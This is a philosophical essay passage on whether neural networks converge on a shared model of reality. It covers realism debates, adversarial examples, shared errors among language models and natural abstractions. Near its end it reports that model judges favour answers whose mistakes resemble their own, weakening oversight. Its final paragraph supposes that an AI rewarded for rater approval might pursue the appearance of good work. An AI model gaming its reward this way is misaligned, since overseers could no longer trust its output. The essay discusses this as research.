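"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also allows an even weaker reading, on which an "event" is any variable that indexes observations and has no further physical meaning. A footnote adds that the joint distribution of these indices could itself be the platonic reality. Few people would deny that networks learn something about that distribution, but on this reading the hypothesis is not a claim about a world beyond the data. Bangachev and colleagues say there is still no consensus on what "Platonic object" the models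 are approaching.

### The parallel with science

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. The usual argument for this view is that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true.

Larry Laudan attacked this argument in his 1981 paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* by listing theories that had been successful but false. For example, nineteenth-century physicists agreed that light was a wave in an invisible substance called the ether, which does not exist. The wave theory even correctly predicted a surprising bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Defenders of realism replied that "ether" had perhaps referred to the electromagnetic field all along. This defends the theory, but it also makes it very hard for a successful theory to be wrong.

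The argument from success is weaker for neural networks in one respect, because the wave theory passed a new kind of test, whereas researchers mostly test networks on more photographs and text of the kind they learned from. A network that associates cows with grass will do well if the test photographs also show cows on grass. On the other hand, a record of which things occur together doesn't depend on the existence of any hidden substance, so less of it could be wrong. Laudan's objection therefore casts doubt on the claim that networks have found what produces the data, but has little force against the claim that they have learned the data's statistics.

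In 1989 John Worrall proposed a compromise, now called structural realism, which holds that science may be right about the structure of the world even when it is wrong about what the world contains. For example, physicists abandoned the ether but kept the equations for how light reflects and refracts. This view suits the platonic hypothesis well, since a kernel contains only relations between inputs. But it also faces an objection older than structural realism.

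### What relations alone can establish

The mathematician Max Newman raised the objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a kernel has four items that form two close pairs. For any four things, such as a spoon, the Moon, a tax form and last Tuesday, we can define a relation that holds only between the spoon and the Moon and between the tax form and last Tuesday. Under that relation, the four things have the same structure as the kernel. So saying that the world contains *some* relation with a given structure means little more than that it contains enough things.

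The claim that networks model the world can be tested if the relation they are supposed to capture is named in advance. Huh and colleagues do this in their theorem, where the relation is how much more often two events occur close together than chance predicts. This could be measured by counting events. However, most experiments on real networks compare networks only with each other, not with a relation measured in the world.

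A second problem is that two networks can have the same structure but refer to different things. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which people there also call "water", isn't H₂O. Everyday photographs and texts from the two planets would be indistinguishable, so networks trained on them could have identical kernels. Yet according to Putnam, "water" refers to a different substance on each planet. This challenges the view that a kernel determines what a network's representations refer to. It matters less for the claim that the networks share a statistical model, because the same statistics would be accurate on both planets.

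Symmetry causes a third problem. If red, yellow, green and blue sit at equal intervals around a circle, a quarter turn puts red where yellow was, yellow where green was, and so on, without changing the distance between any two colours. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the positions, 8 fit the distances equally well, so the distances alone don't determine which position is red. Researchers who compare kernels avoid this problem only because they know which photograph produced each row, so they supply the link to the world themselves.

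### An earlier round of the same debate

Philosophers argued about much of this in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept's meaning is its position in a space of neural activations, with similar concepts close together. For example, faces might occupy a space of about twenty dimensions, one of which could be nose width.

*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) restates objections, first made in 1992, to Churchland's theory that concepts are positions in a semantic space. Closeness in the space is meaningful only if its dimensions already have meanings. In a space of faces, if we replace nose width with the weight of the face's owner, neighbouring faces no longer look alike. If a dimension gets its meaning from a causal link to something in the world, such as red things, then the concept of a dog could get its meaning from a causal link to dogs, and its position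 in the space would be irrelevant. People may also use different dimensions. One person's concept of Nebraska may include its distance from Guadalajara, while another person has never heard of Guadalajara. Churchland's theory doesn't determine whether their concepts of Nebraska are similar.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998) had offered an answer to the 1992 version in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, and they developed that answer in a longer article in 2000. They proposed ignoring the dimensions and correlating the distances between points, which is essentially what neuroscientists later named RSA. On this view, two points in different networks represent the same thing if they have the same distances to all the other points.

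Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received measurements of the light at 12 wavelengths, encoded in three ways to imitate species with different senses. Others received only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627.

| Networks compared | Correlation between their distances |
|---|---|
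| Same encoding, different random seeds | Above 0.87 |
| Different encodings of the light | Above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden neurons (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Light measurements and list numbers (second experiment) | About 0.3 |

The agreement between "species" is less impressive than it looks, because the three encodings of the light were already correlated, at between about 0.6 and nearly 1, and all of the networks had learned the same five labels. Light measurements and list numbers have much less in common. In the second experiment, networks given light measurements agreed much less with networks given list numbers, at 0.3. Their agreement in the first experiment was only somewhat lower than the rest, and Laakso and Cottrell attribute the drop mostly to shorter training in the second.

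Churchland welcomed the method as a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore replied that it shows that two brains or networks can be in similar states even if they have different numbers of neurons, but not that similar states have similar meanings. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also believes that rocks are alive. Their concepts match on three dimensions, but it's doubtful that they have the same concept of a rock.

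The networks that received list numbers are a better example than the rocks. The list was sorted by colour, with the 115 reds first. A state in such a network that seems to represent red could equally well represent "a number up to 115". The network never received a measurement of light. To the extent that its distances match those of a network that did receive one, the match can't show that either network represents colour.

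Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning would be of any use. An imitation diamond is very similar to a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond may not want the imitation. That standard seems too strict here, since a statistical model can be useful and roughly right without matching anybody's concepts exactly. Their warning about what we can conclude from similar states still holds, and it has a counterpart in neuroscience. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed how using RSA to draw conclusions about mechanisms could lead to contradictory findings about primate vision and deep networks.

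### What makes a representation about something

The list numbers are an instance of what Fodor called the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies to the platonic hypothesis. Suppose a brain state normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes also when they see a horse in bad light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the person mistook the horse for one. But the correlations fit just as well with a state that correctly represents "a dog, or a horse in bad light". We also can't determine from them whether the state represents the dog or the pattern of light the dog reflects.

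The paper seems right to conclude that kernel comparisons can't show what networks represent, because they too measure only how states vary with inputs. It is less convincing when it connects the disjunction problem with the way chance inflates similarity scores in large networks. Shuffling the data can correct for chance, but the disjunction problem would remain even if two networks agreed perfectly.

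One family of theories solves the problem by appealing to function. A state represents dogs if it evolved to help an organism deal with dogs, and it is in error when a horse triggers it. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment challenges this idea. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a person, who has no evolutionary history and so, on this theory, apparently has no thoughts about anything. Nicholas Shea's version lets functions arise from learning and feedback as well as from evolution, which would allow trained networks to have representations. It also considers how the rest of the system uses a state.

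Experiments that intervene on a network are therefore better evidence of content than similarity scores are. In the Plato's Key experiment, one model's converted vector for "France" made another model answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of Germany. In the second model, the vector picks out the country whose capital the model should retrieve. But swapping vectors between two language models cannot show whether the vector picks out the country itself or only a place in a web of sentences, which is the Twin Earth question again.

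### Relational readings and the Umwelt

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence and the use of kernels but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the mathematics is entirely about relations and doesn't require a Platonic reality. It instead proposes a reading based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On this reading, categories are useful compressions whose members have overlapping resemblances but no common essence. Images and language go together because human practice connects them, within limits set by physics. The geometry that models share reflects that practice at a particular time, and the practice keeps changing.

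One test of this reading uses Pluto, which astronomers stopped calling a planet in 2006 although it has hardly changed since. If models trained on newer text represent Pluto as less similar to the planets, and still agree with one another, their shared representation reflects the change in classification. The test would need many such cases, though, because the realist can attribute some of them to better knowledge of the world.

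The other rival view comes from biology. Jakob von Uexküll used the word "Umwelt" for the part of the world that an organism can perceive and that matters to it. For example, a tick's Umwelt includes heat gradients, and a bat's includes echoes. Bosch and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks, whose Umwelt depends on their architecture, training data and objectives. They expect two systems to share representations where their Umwelten overlap and to differ elsewhere, without either being wrong.

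| | Platonic hypothesis | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Why capable systems agree | They approach the same best model of the world | They face some of the same demands |
| Why capable systems differ | At least one has learned too little or lacks information | Each may suit its own needs |
| What more capacity and data would do | Remove most differences | Leave systematic differences |

Bosch and colleagues' evidence consists largely of differences between animals. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor where people have three. This is weak evidence against Huh and colleagues, who already expect systems with different information to differ, and who exclude systems built for narrow purposes. The two sides' real disagreement is in the last row of the table. Bosch and colleagues predict that a bigger brain and more data wouldn't give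 a bee human representations, but they consider the question unhelpful for explaining the differences we can observe now.

The Umwelt idea is also rather flexible. Koepke and colleagues describe image models and text models as having overlapping Umwelten, to explain why they agree only coarsely. Bosch and colleagues place the same kinds of model in a single human-centred Umwelt, to explain why they agree so well. Both descriptions are reasonable, but because the idea can explain either result, researchers who use it need to specify in advance how much two Umwelten overlap.

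### How a realist can reply

A realist should probably concede that kernels don't determine what representations refer to, and that human choices shape the data. But the rival accounts still rely on the world to explain the agreement. Bosch and colleagues suggest that vision and language models are similar because both must represent the same coarse causal structure to perform well. That structure is part of the world. They also accept that echoes, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle. The remaining dispute is whether the world has one best representation or many good ones.

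The symmetry problem also looks less serious in practice. Real colours don't form a perfect circle. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so turning the circle would be noticeable. Large sets of concepts seem to be irregular enough that most members can be identified by their similarities to the others. The methods that translate between text models without paired examples depend on this. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program had to match two new words with two new pictures, using only their similarities to known concepts. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, where guessing would give 50%. The same paper reports that a matching method with no known pairs classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 51.1% accuracy, against 10% for guessing.

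The most direct evidence for the realist view is the colour study by Huh and colleagues, because it compares language models with statistics taken from photographs rather than text. The models' maps of colour roughly matched the map from photographs. Abdou and colleagues had found in 2021 that the layout of colours in language models matched human perception more closely as the models grew. Shared training data can't easily explain these results, since the language models were trained without images and the photographs contain no words.

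Colour is an awkward example because it is philosophers' standard case of a quality that depends on the observer. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and two surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same pixel. The map from photographs may also reflect little more than the fact that most surfaces change colour gradually, so similar colours tend to be next to each other. When Laakso and Cottrell grouped their samples by the raw light measurements, greens were scattered among other colours, and the familiar groups appeared only after the networks had learned human colour names. The colour study therefore shows that text carries information about something outside text, which could be either the light itself or the way light affects human eyes.

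Shape would be a better test, since people can both see it and feel it. Huh and colleagues mention William Molyneux's question from 1688, whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognize by sight the shapes they knew by touch. They cite a 2011 study in which children born blind quickly learned to do this after gaining sight. Two senses that work differently can apparently produce compatible representations of the same shapes, though both belong to the same brain.

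*The Platonic Universe*, by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, proposes testing the hypothesis on astronomical data, because researchers can compare the models' representations with the physical parameters that astronomers already use for galaxies. If models trained on different kinds of observation agreed with one another, and their shared layout also followed the galaxies' distances or masses, the agreement would have a check outside the networks. This check wouldn't depend on what people like to photograph, but it would assume that astronomers have those quantities right, which a follower of Laudan might question.

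## Whether networks that agree share human concepts

An accurate model of the world doesn't have to use human concepts. A map that divides a city by drainage basin is as accurate as one that divides it by neighbourhood, but it doesn't show where Chinatown is. Networks could therefore converge on a good model and still group things in ways that people don't. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, gave a reason to expect their groupings to differ from ours.

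### Dreyfus's objection

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay by Hubert and his brother Stuart, argue roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent network has to generalise, which means treating new inputs of the same type as its training examples in the same way.
2. The examples don't determine what counts as the same type.
3. People largely agree on this because they have similar bodies, needs and emotions, and grow up in a culture.
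4. A network has none of these. Its designer can limit which generalisations it is able to learn, but then it only has the designer's sense of what is similar, and can't adapt that sense to new situations.
5. A network that learns for itself will therefore probably generalise in ways that people don't recognise, unless it is very much like a person.

The same examples can fit more than one rule. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles, and with 7 if the amount added grows by one each time. Dreyfus (1992) tells an unsourced story about an army project that trained a network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well on the original photographs but poorly on new ones. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus notes that the network hadn't failed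 by the standard it had learned, because detecting shadows is as legitimate as detecting tanks.

To support the claim about people, he points out that our bodies lead us to see mirror images as similar. We would call a system stupid if it treated mirror images as different but grouped together everything with some red on it. Culture also matters. For example, in a society that the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu described, immediately returning an identical gift is an insult. Members of the culture know this without consulting a rule, though they couldn't learn it from the object itself.

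The premise about examples is logically correct, but the argument is weak where it moves from how people acquire their sense of similarity to what a network can acquire. A network without a body could still learn what people consider similar from the photographs they take and the sentences they write. Dreyfus expected neural networks to fail, but they haven't. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that today's networks seem to contain a lot of structure that people can interpret.

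### What agreement can answer

In 1992, Dreyfus asked whether networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights will all contain the same features, or at least equivalent ones at some level of abstraction. This is the central question of convergence research. He reported that nobody had found such shared features. His main evidence was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, in which researchers had found no consistent features across different starting weights.

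Few individual neurons recur between copies of a language model, but a rotation fitted to some facts can map one model's representation of a country or book not used in the fitting into another model. The representations are surely equivalent at some level of abstraction. This is strong evidence against the idea that each network settles on its own arbitrary way of grouping things.

Agreement between networks can't show that they group things as humans do. If ten teams had trained ten networks on the army's photographs, all ten might have learned to detect shadows and so agreed almost perfectly. Dreyfus, questioning the rationalist view that intelligent behaviour requires a theory of its subject, wrote that a chess network might have such a theory even if no chess master could recognise its features.

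To find out whether the features that networks share are also human ones, we have to compare networks with people. Some evidence suggests they are. For example, Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions that recur across vision models predict human judgements of similarity better than other dimensions do. Two other kinds of evidence give more reason for doubt.

### Adversarial examples that fool many networks

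An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often in a way people can't see, to make a network give the wrong answer. An image altered to fool one network often fools others, including those with different architectures and training samples.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain this by features that networks use and people don't. Let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. They call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if it remains so after an attacker has made the worst small change δ to each image:

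useful: E[y·f(x)] > 0

robust: E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels is on average 0.05 units brighter than mid-grey in dog photographs and 0.05 units darker in cat photographs, but varies independently by about 1 unit. A single pixel predicts the animal barely better than chance, but the sum of all 1,000 identifies it 94% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of the dog photographs by 0.1 units and brightens every pixel of the cat photographs by the same amount, accuracy drops to 6%.

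To test whether real networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the altered photographs look mislabelled, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

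| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class (for example, every dog towards "cat") and labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because a network that had learned from the visible shapes would call every dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The new network could only have done well by learning the faint patterns the alterations added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

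Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on photographs altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these photographs. We would expect this if adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share features.

These results fit Dreyfus's objection well. The networks agree on features that help them classify new photographs but that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making networks both robust and interpretable will require building human assumptions into their training. Dreyfus would have said that such training gives the network only its designer's sense of similarity.

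Later work has made the case less clear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the faint patterns are useful to networks that learn in other ways. They made one set of images that kept only the robust features of CIFAR-10 photographs and another that kept only the non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set using labels, contrastive learning, filling in missing patches, or removing noise. For each method, they measured how well a simple classifier could use the resulting representation, as a fraction of what the same method achieved with ordinary photographs. The lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods.

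Li and colleagues' results show that agreement on non-robust features that humans don't use is narrower than it first appeared, since it mostly holds among networks trained in the same way. They conclude that these features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, which may go too far. A network trained to fill in missing patches has no labels to indicate which faint patterns matter, so it could fail to learn a pattern that really does distinguish cats from dogs.

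Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions for five classes and represents them as arrows 72° apart, with dog at 0°, cat at 72° and truck at 144°. A unit of evidence for "truck" then raises the cat score by 0.31 and lowers the dog score by 0.81, a swing of 1.12 towards "cat". A unit of evidence for "cat" produces a swing of only 0.69. An attacker can therefore make the network classify a dog as a cat largely by adding weak evidence for other classes, as long as none of those classes ends up with the highest score.

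Two networks that arrange their feature vectors in the same way are vulnerable to the same attacks. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial tasks, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more alike. Attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer also had the structure that the theory predicts. If this is why adversarial examples transfer, networks may share a way of packing features together rather than a non-human concept of a cat, and each of those features could be one that people would recognise.

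Stevinson and colleagues say their account complements that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests the link between superposition and robustness in toy models and a ResNet. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two explanations. Training a network to resist attacks makes it abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack. The network dropped exactly the non-robust features when the researchers used artificial data whose robust and non-robust features they had chosen in advance.

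Some adversarial examples may not depend on a shared feature or a shared arrangement. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in one particular network's weights. Experiments in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggest that people can see some of the patterns that networks respond to when they look for them. People chose the label they thought a computer would give an adversarial image, and for most of the images they were right more often than chance would predict. They might not have used the same labels themselves.

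### Language models that make the same mistakes

If language models agreed only because they knew the right answers, their wrong answers would match only by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

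| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture.

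Accuracy has a larger effect on shared errors on the Helm leaderboard than on Hugging Face. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two Helm models from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face, the corresponding figures are 40% and 45%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement we would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

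CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right 49% of the time. Both would be wrong 9% of the time, and a third of those times they would pick the same wrong option, which adds 3% for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also reflects how confident they are.

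Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and preliminary results suggested that switching to an architecture such as Mamba might not be enough to make the models' mistakes more varied.

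Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

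These studies show that models share errors as well as correct answers, but they don't show that the shared errors are non-human. Many people would say that Mercury is the hottest planet because it is closest to the Sun, but Venus is hotter. Two models that both choose Mercury may have learned this misconception from humans. Both studies calculate chance agreement as if all wrong answers were equally likely to be chosen, so they can't distinguish human misconceptions from mistakes that only models make. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because the best models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

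Researchers would need to know which wrong answers people choose on the same questions. The related evidence is mixed. Goel and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which image models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did, though the models had something in common that people don't. Both studies of mistakes used models that are now well behind the best ones, so the overlap may have changed.

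### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is an alternative to Dreyfus's view. Under this hypothesis, many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts if they live in the same environment, because the environment makes some summaries more useful than others. People and networks could then share a concept of temperature or of a tree without having similar bodies.

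Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one mind's concept must be available to another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations by a hidden variable, called a latent. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- **Agreement on observations.** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
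- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once we know the latent, learning X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Alice could work out the value of her latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent fully determines it, whatever other concepts Bob uses.

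Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent once we know the value of Bob's latent. Redundancy lets us calculate Alice's latent from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same result. Two independent quantities can be guaranteed to match only if neither can vary, so Alice's latent must have a single possible value once we know Bob's. If Bob's latent is natural as well, each determines the other, and the two contain the same information.

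The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each accounts for everything the two share. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can compute it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is a standard example. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, either state is enough to determine the temperature, and the two states are almost independent given the temperature. Anyone who predicts both regions correctly must have a latent that determines the temperature, even if they have never heard of temperature.

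The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and flips it 1,000 more times. Unless the bias is close to one half, both batches will have the same majority. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

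### How much the theorem guarantees

The assumptions are hard for real networks to meet. People and networks rarely make the same predictions about anything as complicated as a photograph. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either part of the world and the parts are independent once we know that quantity.

Whether a latent is natural also depends on how we divide the world into parts, and Wentworth and Lorell assume the agents can agree on this division. If X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of one photograph from Dreyfus's tank story, both show whether the sun was shining, but a tank behind a tree on the left appears in only one. The natural latent is then the weather, which the army's network supposedly learned. If X₁ and X₂ are instead two photographs of the same spot taken a week apart, a parked tank appears in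 both, while the weather may have changed.

The theorem shows only that Bob has enough information to find Alice's concept, not that he uses it or that she could easily locate it in his head. Bob is allowed to use X₁ itself as his latent, so his "concept" could be a complete list of the positions and speeds of the gas molecules in one region. That list determines the temperature, which Bob may never have calculated. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what the parts share. This is plausible, but they present it as an intuition rather than a theorem.

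The hypothesis matters for AI because people specify goals in terms of their own concepts. Someone who asks an AI to keep a greenhouse at 20°C needs the AI's concept of temperature to match their own. If the concept is a natural latent, an AI that predicts the greenhouse well has the information needed to follow the instruction, and the remaining problem is to find that information and connect the instruction to it. Wentworth and Lorell propose that people and AIs could communicate by finding parts of the world that have natural latents and using words for those.

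Concepts such as "insult" are harder, because they don't depend on physical properties alone. Nothing physical about a gift makes it insulting to give it immediately in return for another. But if everyone at a party reacts to the gift, each guest's reaction may reveal that it was an insult, so the concept could be a natural latent over people's behaviour. An AI could then learn it by observing people, without a body or culture of its own. Nobody has shown that the concepts people care about most, such as fairness or consent, work this way. People often disagree about whether something was fair, so one person's reaction may not reveal much about another's.

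### Having a concept and acting on it

An AI may represent exactly the concept a person has in mind and still not act on it as that person wants. For example, a model that can recognise insults can use that ability to avoid them or to write more effective ones.

As Dreyfus pointed out, training examples don't determine how a network will generalise. They may also fail to determine which of its concepts will control its behaviour. In the fixed-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the visible dog and the faint cat pattern both predicted the label "cat" during training. On ordinary photographs, where the two pointed to different labels, the network often assigned the label indicated by the faint pattern.

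The same ambiguity can affect an AI's goals. If developers reward an AI whenever human raters approve of its work, the rewards are consistent with both doing the work well and making it look good to the raters. An AI could fully share the human concepts of both goals and still pursue the wrong one.
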